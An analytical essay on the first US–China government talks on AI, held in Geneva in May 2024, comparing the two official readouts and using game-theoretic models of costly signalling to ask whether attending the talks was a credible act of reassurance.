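# The May 2024 US–China AI Talks in Geneva as an Act of Reassurance

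## What happened in Geneva on 14 May 2024

The US–China talks in Geneva in May 2024 were the first meeting between the two governments devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). One question is whether attending was a costly act of reassurance. An act is costly in this sense if a state with worse intentions would have been less willing to perform it, which gives the other side good reason to think better of the sender's intentions.

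The two delegations met behind closed doors in a Geneva hotel on Tuesday, 14 May. The talks lasted seven hours, and each side sent roughly nine officials, according to The Japan Times (2024). It was unclear to reporters in the city why the two governments had chosen Geneva, according to the Associated Press' *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. Most of what the public knows about the conversation comes from the short readout, or official summary of the closed meeting, that each government issued the next day.

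### From Woodside to Geneva

The talks started as one item at a summit between President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023, held at an estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. American officials call it the Woodside summit, and Chinese officials call it the San Francisco summit. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety "through U.S.-China government talks". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists government talks on AI, along with a working group on narcotics, as part of an agreement to promote dialogue and cooperation in various areas. Unlike the American readout, it gives the AI talks no purpose of their own, and elsewhere it reports that Xi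 listed AI among the fields in which the two countries should cooperate.

The dispute that came up again in Geneva had already arisen at Woodside. Xi complained there that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's interests, and he asked for steps to lift the sanctions. Export controls are the US rules restricting the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China. The White House introduced those on high-end AI chips in October 2022 (Han 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*). Biden maintained that the United States would continue to keep its advanced technology from being used against its own security.

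Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, and Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, discussed the matter in Bangkok on 26 and 27 January 2024. Again the two governments differed in how firmly they described the result. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) says the two men "discussed next steps" towards a dialogue in the spring. *China, U.S. agree to boost cooperation in anti-drug, AI* (2024), by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, says they agreed to hold the first meeting of a "dialogue mechanism" that spring, a phrase that suggests a standing arrangement. A senior American official who briefed the press on 27 January had no date to offer and said that such channels "do not indicate a change in approach on the PRC", the People's Republic of China, according to the White House transcript (2024). A few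 days later, Sullivan spoke of progress towards starting a dialogue, according to Magnier's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*.

The firm announcement came three months later, during Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. On 26 April he said that the first talks would take place "in the coming weeks", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’* (2024). The Chinese government listed the meeting under the third point of a five-point consensus, published in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach five-point consensus at Beijing meeting* (2024). Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, presented the consensus to the press, less than three weeks before he led the Chinese side in Geneva. At the same briefing, he described American measures on trade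 and technology as steps to "contain and block China", according to CCTV+'s *China-Blinken Visit/Briefing* (2024).

News reports differ on when the two governments decided to meet. *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt) places the agreement in Beijing in April, while American officials cited by NY1 placed it in Bangkok in January. Both can be right, since the two sides agreed in Bangkok to meet in the spring and committed publicly in Beijing. Over these months they discussed the agenda and goals of the talks several times. The Americans also consulted allies and planned to convey the allies' concerns in Geneva in what officials called a "unified message".

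### What American officials said beforehand

On 10 May, four days before the meeting, senior US officials briefed reporters by telephone on condition of anonymity. They defined the talks largely by what the talks would exclude. One official said in Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* that the talks would concentrate on risk and safety, particularly for advanced systems. The officials expected no concrete results and, Han reported, no joint statement. The talks would not promote "any form of technical collaboration" or joint frontier research. The official added that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation".

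These exclusions, which American officials announced publicly before the talks began, covered the main things China was thought to want. Xi had asked at Woodside for relief from American restrictions. The Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, had written in April that Beijing would prefer to discuss developing AI cooperatively, whereas Washington cared most about managing high-risk frontier models.

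The talks were to be limited to an exchange of views, in which each side would explain how it defined "risk" and "safety", what it was doing at home, and how it saw international governance. The Americans planned to describe the voluntary commitments they had obtained from leading AI companies and the safety tests they required (Keaten, 2024, *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*). They also planned to object to China's use of AI. An official said on the call that China was deploying it across civilian, military and national security sectors, often in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

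The officials gave two reasons for attending. The first was that communication on critical AI risks could make the world safer, even between governments that disagreed on much else. The other was American standing with third countries. A second official told reporters that American credibility with much of the world on AI safety would grow "if we're seen as engaging seriously with the PRC". The Chinese government may also have wanted to influence how other countries saw it. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Han that China's motives included showing that it was a responsible power willing to lead in international governance, and gaining insight and influence through such discussions.

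The officials declined to name the specific risks they expected to raise (The Washington Times, 2024). One told reporters that election interference was "not specifically on the agenda" (Breaking Defense, 2024). Asked about Chinese hacking, officials said only that each side would discuss its concerns. It is least clear whether nuclear weapons were to be discussed. The State Department had been pressing China to match an American declaration that only humans would decide on their use. Capelouto (2024), in *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals*, listed the subject among those probably off the agenda, but the official quoted by Martina and Hunnicutt had declined to prejudge specifics and expected "a discussion of the full range of risks".

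Both governments announced the meeting on 13 May. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (Watson, 2024) gave one subject, which was how the two governments understood the risks of advanced AI systems and sought to address them. The Chinese Foreign Ministry gave three, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024): technological risks, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern". The last phrase left room for grievances, as did the American briefing's promise of a chance to communicate "respective areas of concern", so neither delegation could have been much surprised when the other brought complaints.

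### The delegations

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American team. Chhabra worked at the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. He was its senior director for technology and national security, and also held the title of special assistant to the president. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They were joined by officials from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce, whose export controls China had repeatedly attacked.

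Yang Tao headed the Chinese team. Besides his own ministry it drew on five bodies:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state planning agency
- the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, an organ of the Communist Party

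Reports published before the meeting had mentioned only the Foreign Ministry and the planning agency. The lists of agencies that the two governments gave afterwards match, and neither includes a defence ministry. In a minor difference, the Chinese Foreign Ministry described Yang, Center and Chhabra as co-chairs, while the White House named its own two leaders and no Chinese official.

### The two readouts

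The White House issued its readout on 15 May through Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson. Yang's department posted the Chinese text on social media the same day. Keaten (2024) notes in *US cites 'misuse' of AI by China and others* that the talks did not come up at the Foreign Ministry's regular press briefing in Beijing that day. The comparison below uses the newsletter Geopolitechs' (2024) English translation of the full Chinese post.

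| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry, translated by Geopolitechs |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| AI risk | Both sides exchanged perspectives on their approaches to safety and risk management | Both sides presented their views on risks and on governance measures |
| Benefits | AI should serve sustainable development in developing and developed countries | AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and should aid economic and social development |
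| International rules | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A widely accepted global framework, with the United Nations in a leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" in the field of AI |
| Later contact | A need for open lines of communication on AI risk and safety | Willingness to strengthen communication with other countries, including the United States |
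| Views credited to both sides | None, apart from the exchange itself | AI brings opportunities and risks; both will carry out the leaders' San Francisco consensus |

The two governments' accounts have only a little in common. Both governments reported that they had explained their approaches to AI risk, both spoke well of the technology's benefits, and both traced the meeting to the November 2023 summit. The Chinese ministry also said that the two sides shared a recognition and a commitment. Watson described only the exchange of perspectives and the two presidents' earlier position as joint, and presented every other position in her statement as that of the United States alone. Nothing in her statement contradicts the Chinese version, though, and the points that only the ministry described as shared are mild ones that Biden and Xi had already more or less accepted.

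Both governments wanted a broad consensus on international rules, but only China named a place to build it, the United Nations. Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) observed that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. Only the White House wrote of "open lines of communication", which it called an important part of "responsibly managing competition". China addressed its offer of more communication to the whole world, including the United States.

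Each complaint appears in only one of the two readouts. Watson did not say what kind of misuse she meant, or who besides China had engaged in it. The target of the Chinese complaint is clearer, since the Foreign Ministry had long objected to the American chip rules. But its tone in English depends on the translator, so arguments that rely on how angry it sounds are weak. In Geopolitechs' version, China expresses a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), carried on the Chinese government's website, translates this as a "solemn position" on "restrictions and repression". The state newspaper's account, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), uses "firm stance" and "restrictions and suppression". The United Nations has a "leading role"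 in one English version and is the "main channel" in the other two.

### Gaps in the public record

The two governments issued no joint statement and published no transcript. Neither readout says there would be a second meeting. Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed judging the talks' success by whether they continued, in a remark quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. Teams from the two countries held talks on AI in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

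Some accounts of the meeting go beyond the official readouts. The Japan Times reported that officials on both sides stressed a wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer, but neither readout mentions nuclear weapons. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) says the Chinese delegates sought to reverse American limits on technology transfer and proposed joint research projects. The first claim fits the Chinese readout. The article gives no source for the second, and neither government mentioned such a proposal, though it would match the preference that the Institute for China-America Studies had described in April.

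Other commentators relied almost entirely on the published statements. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, published Manoj Harjani's commentary *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) a week after the meeting. Harjani called the talks a positive sign given how tense relations were, and based his warning about future friction on the single Chinese sentence about American restrictions.

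## What makes an act of reassurance costly

When Harjani called the Geneva talks a positive sign, he was inferring intentions from an act. Governments also have to infer a rival's intentions from what it says and does. But a hostile government also wants its rivals to trust it, so it too may accept an invitation, send a competent delegation and describe the discussion as constructive.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states want to look friendly because distrusted states face opposition. Governments that fear a rival take measures to make themselves less vulnerable to it. A hostile state that looks friendly escapes those measures and is then better placed to exploit the others later. The American chip controls are such a measure, at least as Washington presents them, and China would gain from their removal whatever its intentions. Yoder adds that a state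 has reason to reassure a rival only if the rival is unsure of the state's goals, and only if those goals do not conflict with the rival's so badly that the state would rather press its demands at once. In coercive bargaining, by contrast, a state tries to look less accommodating than it is.

Scholars of international relations call a state's hidden intentions its type. The theory usually allows for two types, trustworthy and untrustworthy, a great simplification because ministries within a government often want different things. Cheap talk is any statement or gesture that costs nothing to make, so both types can make it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives private diplomatic assurances as a standard example. An act produces separation when trustworthy states perform it and untrustworthy ones do not, so observers can tell them apart.

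### Kydd's theory of reassurance

The best-known account of how states can achieve separation comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd, who set it out in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He discussed this result in light of Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

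*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains the model with the following payoffs, where a higher number is better for the state concerned.

| Outcome | Payoff to a trustworthy state | Payoff to an untrustworthy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

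Trustworthy and untrustworthy states lose the same amount if the other side exploits them. But a trustworthy state likes mutual cooperation best, while an untrustworthy state likes exploiting the other side best. So only an untrustworthy state gives something up whenever it cooperates with a partner it could have exploited.

Kydd defines trust as the probability that the other side is trustworthy. Suppose two states meet only once and choose at the same moment, and each expects a trustworthy rival to cooperate. With these payoffs, a trustworthy state does better to cooperate only if its trust is at least one half. Below that level, two trustworthy states will compete, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

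Kydd's solution is to have the states interact twice. In the first round, they face a choice with different stakes from the main one, and each sees what the other does before making the main choice. If the first-round stakes are trivial, untrustworthy states cooperate too, since they lose little by waiting for a better opportunity. If the stakes are very high, even trustworthy states will not take the risk. At some level in between, only trustworthy states cooperate.

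The payoffs above determine that middle range. Suppose that each state's trust is 0.30, and let *s* be the ratio of first-round stakes to second-round stakes. An untrustworthy state that exploits its rival immediately can expect 0.6*s*, and gains nothing in the second round because it has revealed its type. If it cooperates first in order to exploit later, it can expect 0.6 − 0.4*s*. Immediate exploitation is therefore better when *s* is above 0.6. A trustworthy state can expect 0.6 − 0.1*s* if it cooperates first and 0.3*s* if it refuses, so it will cooperate as long as *s* is below 1.5. The first round therefore separates the two types when its stakes are between 0.6 and 1.5 times those of the second.

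Lower trust moves this range down and narrows it but never eliminates it, which is why Kydd could write that trustworthy states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". If trust is only 0.10, the same calculation gives stakes between 0.20 and 0.25, so two governments that deeply distrust each other would have to set the stakes of their first step with a precision that diplomacy rarely allows.

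Offensive realists doubt that the middle range is useful in practice. They argue that a cooperative step is nearly always either too dangerous for a trustworthy state or so safe that a hostile one would take it too, so states must assume the worst. Yoder and Haynes tested the theory in a laboratory at Purdue University with 321 subjects, almost all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random and assigned each a type. Each player knew only the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The pairs played a first round with varying stakes, guessed each other's type for a small reward, and then played a second round for up to a dollar.

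The results partly support both sides. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate, as Kydd's theory implies. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, but nearly 85 per cent when they were highest, so cooperation revealed more when it was riskier. But initial distrust reduced cooperation more than the theory predicts. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was one third, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a weak guide to how governments behave, but Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, so unfavourable conditions cannot explain the shortfall. The finding suggests that first meetings between rivals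 may not lead to cooperation, because they tend to involve low stakes and deep distrust.

### How much an observer should learn

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the amount by which an act should change an observer's mind. Let *p* be the observer's prior belief that the rival is trustworthy. Let *qT* be the chance that a trustworthy rival would attend a meeting, and *qU* the chance that an untrustworthy one would. If the rival attends, the observer's new belief, or posterior, should be:

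posterior = *p*·*qT* / (*p*·*qT* + (1 − *p*)·*qU*)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the rival is trustworthy and attends, and the bottom is the chance that it attends, whichever type it is. To find the belief after a refusal, the observer replaces *qT* and *qU* with 1 − *qT* and 1 − *qU*.

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the rule works and are not estimates for the United States or China. In both rows, the observer starts with trust of 0.30.

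| Act | *qT* | *qU* | Trust if the rival performs it | Trust if the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending an easy meeting | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| A more demanding act | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

For the easy meeting, the probability that the rival is trustworthy and attends is 0.30 × 0.95, or 0.285. Adding the probability that it is untrustworthy and attends, 0.70 × 0.90, gives an overall chance of attendance of 0.915. Dividing 0.285 by 0.915 gives 0.31, so attendance barely raises the observer's estimate that the rival is trustworthy, which started at 0.30. The change is small because a trustworthy rival was hardly more likely to attend than an untrustworthy one.

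Refusal would have been much more informative, because an untrustworthy rival is twice as likely to refuse as a trustworthy one. It would have lowered trust from 0.30 to 0.18. A government may therefore have good reason to attend a meeting that barely improves its reputation, because staying away would harm it. In that case the observer learns little from its attendance, however sincerely the delegates speak.

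The more demanding act raises trust to 0.75, even though a trustworthy rival is less likely to perform it than to attend the easy meeting. The change in trust depends on the ratio between a trustworthy rival's chance of performing an act and an untrustworthy rival's. That ratio is seven for the demanding act but only about 1.06 for the easy meeting.

Nobody knows the true values of *qT* and *qU* for a real government, but the rule shows how observers can accept the same facts about a meeting and disagree about its meaning. If an observer thinks an untrustworthy rival would have attended only half the time, *qU* is 0.50 instead of 0.90, and attendance raises trust from 0.30 to 0.45. Observers who disagree about whether Geneva was reassuring therefore disagree largely about whether an untrustworthy government would have accepted the same invitation.

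### Why expense is not enough

A costly act of reassurance is convincing only if its cost deters untrustworthy states without deterring trustworthy ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being trusted is worth 4 to a trustworthy state and 6 to an untrustworthy one, which can use the trust to exploit its rival later. Suppose also that the act which wins trust costs every state 5. The trustworthy state would lose 1 by performing it, so it refuses, while the untrustworthy state would gain 1, so it goes ahead.

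Changing the cost of the act does not make it reassuring as long as the cost is the same for trustworthy and untrustworthy states. If the cost is below 4, both perform the act, and if it is above 6, neither does. Between 4 and 6, only the untrustworthy state performs it.

Now suppose that the act is admitting inspectors, and that inspections cost the trustworthy state 2 and the untrustworthy state 9, because the untrustworthy state has something to hide. The trustworthy state admits them, for a net gain of 2. The untrustworthy state keeps them out because admitting them would mean a net loss of 3. The inspections therefore distinguish the two types of state, even though they cost the trustworthy state less than the flat cost of 5 would have.

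More generally, Yoder argues that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything. Yoder and Haynes explain that arms cuts come close to this because they hurt a state that plans to expand much more than one that does not. Membership conditions can work similarly. *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2001), by Kydd, applied the idea to NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Candidates had to meet the alliance's standards, and states more committed to cooperation would be more willing to do so.

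Such signals are harder to find in practice than the inspection example suggests. Yoder argues that the best-known acts of reassurance usually put honest states at some disadvantage too, since a state that cuts its forces is less able to defend itself. This makes honest states hesitate, which makes it easier for dishonest states to pass for honest ones while doing little.

Yoder also points out that it can be hard to tell which issue motivates a cooperative act. A rival may cooperate because it shares the observer's goals on the issue the observer cares about most, or because of some lesser interest. An untrustworthy state will encourage the first interpretation. Talks on AI raise this problem. A government might attend them because it worries about accidents, wants better relations in general, or wants to improve its standing with third countries.

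### Four kinds of cost

Until recently, scholars worked with two kinds of costly signal, which the political scientist James Fearon described in 1997. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) distinguished four, based on when the sender incurs the cost and whether its size depends on what the sender does later. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from CSET, the Georgetown centre where Toner works, applied all four to AI.

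| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of its later conduct | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models |
| Sunk | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | At once | It recovers some or all of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

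Tying hands usually works through audience costs, the political damage a government suffers at home or abroad for breaking its word. A sunk cost can't be recovered whatever the sender does later, so it can only reveal how much the sender wanted to send the signal. Installment costs also reveal willingness to pay, but observers may doubt that the payments will continue. A reducible cost gives the sender a reason to behave as it promised, because doing so offsets part of the cost. In Quek's example, which concerns threats rather than reassurance, a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them immediately and recovers some of their value if it goes to war, because fewer of its people will die.

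One act can carry several of these costs. Quek notes that when the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the maintenance is an installment cost. A diplomatic channel can also combine costs. Preparing a meeting takes officials' time, and keeping the channel open requires staff for as long as it lasts. By publicly promising a second meeting, each government would also risk some embarrassment if it didn't happen.

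CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down or fails to keep its word, which does not quite fit all four types. The definition fits tying hands and, in effect, reducible costs, but a government pays sunk and installment costs even if it keeps its word. The difference affects how one should judge a meeting, because a government can spend a great deal on preparing for talks and still be free to abandon them the next day at no further cost.

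Quek also tested whether people find the four kinds convincing. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal had cost the country nothing, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, depending on the version. For sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 when the cost was zero, 2.99 when it was 2 and 4.27 when it was 10. Tying hands and installment costs produced a similar pattern, in which a low-cost signal was no more credible than one without a cost. A low cost raised the average rating only when the cost was reducible, from 3.11 to 4.04, and a high cost raised it further to 4.95.

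The participants were judging threats between imaginary countries, so the results may not carry over to reassurance between real ones. If they do, a slightly costly gesture may persuade nobody. Quek, following Fearon, suggests this is because a sender that could have made a costlier gesture and chose not to may reveal how little it cares.

### Sunk costs and a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest, two researchers at AI policy institutes, use the same four categories to ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the hardest case they consider, the United States is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning that it could get its way using any form of power and keep that position indefinitely. A rival that expected this might attack first.

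They argue that sunk costs cannot demonstrate restraint in such a case. Both a restrained and an aggressive United States would want to avoid an attack while they were still building the technology. The aggressive one would want this more, since it would also gain the chance to dominate its rivals afterwards. By then the sunk cost would not affect what either chose to do. An aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would accept, wait until it had the advantage, and then use it. This is the same problem as with the flat price of 5, with the untrustworthy type placing the higher value on being trusted.

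Installment costs fail for much the same reason. Tying hands would work only if the penalty for breaking a promise exceeded the gains from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that it would, because American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary and other countries might have lost the power to do so. They think reducible costs are more promising. The United States could, for example, place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. But the sums would have to be enormous, and there is little precedent for this.

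The argument depends heavily on assuming a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such an advantage may be impossible, and that reassurance becomes easier if rivals are unsure whether the United States could obtain it or would want to use it in that way. Neither government had anything like it in May 2024. When states must keep dealing with each other, a trustworthy government may well value trust more than an untrustworthy one does, because it can expect years of cooperation, while a cheat expects to lose the benefit once its rival finds out. If trust is worth 6 to the trustworthy state and 4 to the untrustworthy one, an act that costs either state 5 separates them correctly, since only the trustworthy state gains from it. The time and effort the two governments spent on Geneva could therefore have been reassuring in principle. Patell and Guest's argument is a reason to ask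 which type of government had more to gain from looking trustworthy.

Another difficulty arises even without that assumption. Most models treat a state's type as fixed, but governments change, and so do the people in them. Even if the Biden administration had sent a wholly convincing signal in May 2024, it would have given China only limited information about the administration that took office the following January.

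### A test for the Geneva talks

Applied to attendance at Geneva, the theory leaves three questions to answer about each government:

1. What did it give up by attending?
2. Would an insincere government have given that up too?
3. Could the other side observe what it gave up?

To reassure the other side, a government might give up political support at home, freedom to act as it likes later, or an opportunity to exploit the other side. Money spent on the meeting itself is also a sacrifice, but it is persuasive only if an insincere government would have been less willing to spend as much.

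The second question is the hardest, because nobody can observe how an insincere version of the same government would have responded to the same invitation. The best available evidence is what such a government would have stood to gain and lose. A US official mentioned a wish to look responsible to the rest of the world as a motive for Washington, and Tong Zhao mentioned the same motive for Beijing, but this does not help to tell a sincere government from an insincere one, because either could have that wish. A concession that would have interfered with plans to exploit the other side would be far better evidence of sincerity.

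Quek stresses that credibility depends on the costs that the receiver perceives. An official who wins a bitter argument inside the White House for sending a delegation may have incurred a political cost, but that cost cannot reassure Beijing unless Beijing learns of it. The public record is an imperfect guide to what each government knew, because the delegates heard things that outsiders did not and each government's intelligence services may have told it more. CSET also warns that the receiver can misread a signal or see one where the sender intended none. A cost that is obvious to an American reader of the White House readout may have looked different to the Chinese officials in Geneva.

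## The view that neither government gave anything up

A sceptic would say that neither government gave anything up by attending the Geneva talks. On this view, the delegates described their policies, aired their complaints and went home with all their governments' options still open. The sceptic can point to concessions that the two governments could have made but did not, and to measures that the United States took or prepared against China in the eight days ending with the talks.

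### What the two sides could have conceded

China most wanted relief from the American chip controls. Granting it would have been evidence that the United States wanted only to protect itself, because a United States that hoped to dominate China through AI would be less willing to sell it advanced chips. Even a modest step, such as a promise to consult before tightening the rules, would have given Beijing some evidence of American intentions. But before the meeting, American officials had ruled out bargaining over the controls. One of them did tell Han that Washington was open to a channel for discussing such issues, so the Chinese delegates could complain about the controls but had little prospect of changing them.

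The two governments could also have agreed to limit some use of AI, most obviously by pledging that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States had already made that declaration, so a joint pledge would have required a new concession only from China. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported that an American official declined before the talks to comment on the chances of such a pledge. *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, May 17, 2024* (Peterson, Sperzel and Shats, 2024) noted that China had still not responded to the American request two days after the talks, and that neither readout mentioned military uses of AI. Neither government reported pausing the development of any AI system.

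Inspections or shared safety data would have been stronger evidence of good intentions, but the Americans had ruled out technical collaboration before the talks, and nothing on the public record suggests that China offered access to its laboratories. If China-US Focus is right that China proposed joint research projects, they would not have been a concession, because an untrustworthy China would have wanted to see American research at least as much as a trustworthy one. In early June Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that the United States wanted to continue the dialogue. China-US Focus suggests that the two governments could discuss, for example, how each aligns advanced AI with human values. That would have been an exchange of information without inspections.

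A joint text would have been easier to produce. China agreed on language about AI with two other governments that month. On 6 May, Xi and President Emmanuel Macron of France pledged effective measures against the risks of AI, according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024). China and Russia went further in the joint statement from their summit of 16 and 17 May, circulated by the United Nations (2024), agreeing to hold regular consultations on AI and coordinate their positions on its regulation. They also opposed the use of "technological monopolies" to obstruct other countries' AI development, evidently referring to American policy.

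The lack of a similar text from Geneva is weak evidence for the sceptic, though, because such texts can also require little of the governments that sign them. China and Russia called for "proper handling of the military application of AI" without explaining what would be proper. The United States and China could have signed a sentence like that without changing anything they were doing.

In May 2024 the two governments announced neither a date for a second meeting nor a dedicated communication channel for AI. A fixed date would have constrained both governments slightly. They took that step in September 2026, when they set the next round of talks for November and agreed to create a channel for AI, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026).

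### American pressure in the same days

The United States did not ease its pressure on China in the days before the talks.

| Date in May 2024 | American measure | Status on the day of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | The Commerce Department revokes licences to sell certain chips to Huawei | In effect |
| 8 May | Reuters reports a plan to restrict exports of AI models | Under consideration, with no rule proposed |
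| 9 May | The Commerce Department adds 37 Chinese entities to its Entity List | Announced, with the rule published on 14 May |
| 14 May | Biden orders higher tariffs on $18 billion of Chinese goods | Announced, but about 90 days from taking effect |

Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, had been on an American trade restriction list since 2019, so its suppliers needed special licences. Alper, Potkin and Shepardson (2024) reported in *US revokes Intel, Qualcomm's export licenses to sell to China's Huawei* that the Commerce Department had withdrawn licences covering chips for laptops and handsets. The department confirmed that it had revoked some licences but would not name the companies. Clarke reported in *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei* that Intel and Qualcomm later confirmed the decision and its date in filings with the American securities regulator.

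The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American companies may supply only under restrictions. The 37 additions brought the number of Chinese entries under Biden to 355, more than under any earlier administration, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 37 PRC Entities to Entity List* (2024). The department linked the additions to Chinese quantum and aerospace programmes and to Russia's war in Ukraine. The bureau's rule, *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), appeared in the government's official journal on the day the delegations met.

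The plan to restrict AI models was the closest to the subject of the talks. At the time, American companies could sell access to their most advanced closed-source models, whose software and training data they keep secret, to almost anyone. Reuters' *US eyes curbs on China's access to AI software* (2024) described early work in the Commerce Department on limiting such exports. Officials were considering a rule for models trained with more computing power than the threshold in Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. No existing model was thought to have reached that threshold, so the rule would probably have affected only future ones. The officials were far from a final proposal, so the plan is evidence only of what Washington was willing to consider. Congress was separately considering a bill on AI exports, to which the Chinese Foreign Ministry objected on 10 May.

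The tariffs were the most public of the measures. Biden raised the rate on Chinese semiconductors from 25 to 50 per cent by 2025 and on electric vehicles from 25 to 100 per cent in 2024, according to the White House's *President Biden Takes Action to Protect American Workers and Businesses* (2024). The stated purpose was to make China abandon unfair practices on technology transfer, intellectual property and innovation. The argument for the semiconductor tariff was based on China's rapidly growing production of older types of chip, not the advanced ones that the export controls cover. Reuters' *What are Biden's new tariffs on China goods?* (2024) reported an expected delay of about 90 days, so Biden had announced the increases but not yet imposed them when the delegations met.

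China's Commerce Ministry replied that the tariffs broke Biden's commitment not to "seek to suppress and contain China's development", as Peterson and colleagues recorded. Fair or not, the accusation is a reason to doubt that anything said in Geneva could have reassured China. If Chinese officials believed that Biden had just broken his own assurance, they would have given little weight to new ones from officials far below him.

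The Huawei decision also threatened the sales of American suppliers. The loss may have been small, since Qualcomm had already told investors that it expected no chip revenue from Huawei after 2024. Still, Washington risked some American business to press China and made no comparable sacrifice to reassure it. An official in Beijing who trusted acts that required sacrifice more than words would have learned more from the Huawei decision than from the talks.

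None of this proves that the White House timed the measures to coincide with Geneva. The tariffs followed a long review by the US Trade Representative, and the Huawei decision followed pressure from Republicans in Congress, who had objected when Huawei launched its first AI-enabled laptop with an Intel processor in April. The sceptic's argument requires only that attending the talks did not stop the administration from acting. Even that is open to some doubt, because governments rarely announce that they have postponed or softened a measure for the sake of a meeting.

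The United States would have had reason to restrict exports whether it wanted to keep China weak or only feared Chinese military use of its technology, so the pressure alone does not show that its intentions were hostile.

### What China offered

The Chinese readout contains two statements about future conduct. In the official English version published by CGTN, China "stands ready" to strengthen communication with other countries on AI governance, and both sides reaffirmed that they would carry out the consensus their presidents had reached in San Francisco. Neither sets a deadline or describes an act that an outsider could check. The AI part of that consensus was an agreement to hold government talks, which the two sides were already doing.

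China's support for international rules was not new either. It had signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain in November 2023, and in March 2024 it co-sponsored an American-led resolution on AI at the United Nations. China gave nothing up by repeating these positions in Geneva, or by making the general promise to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

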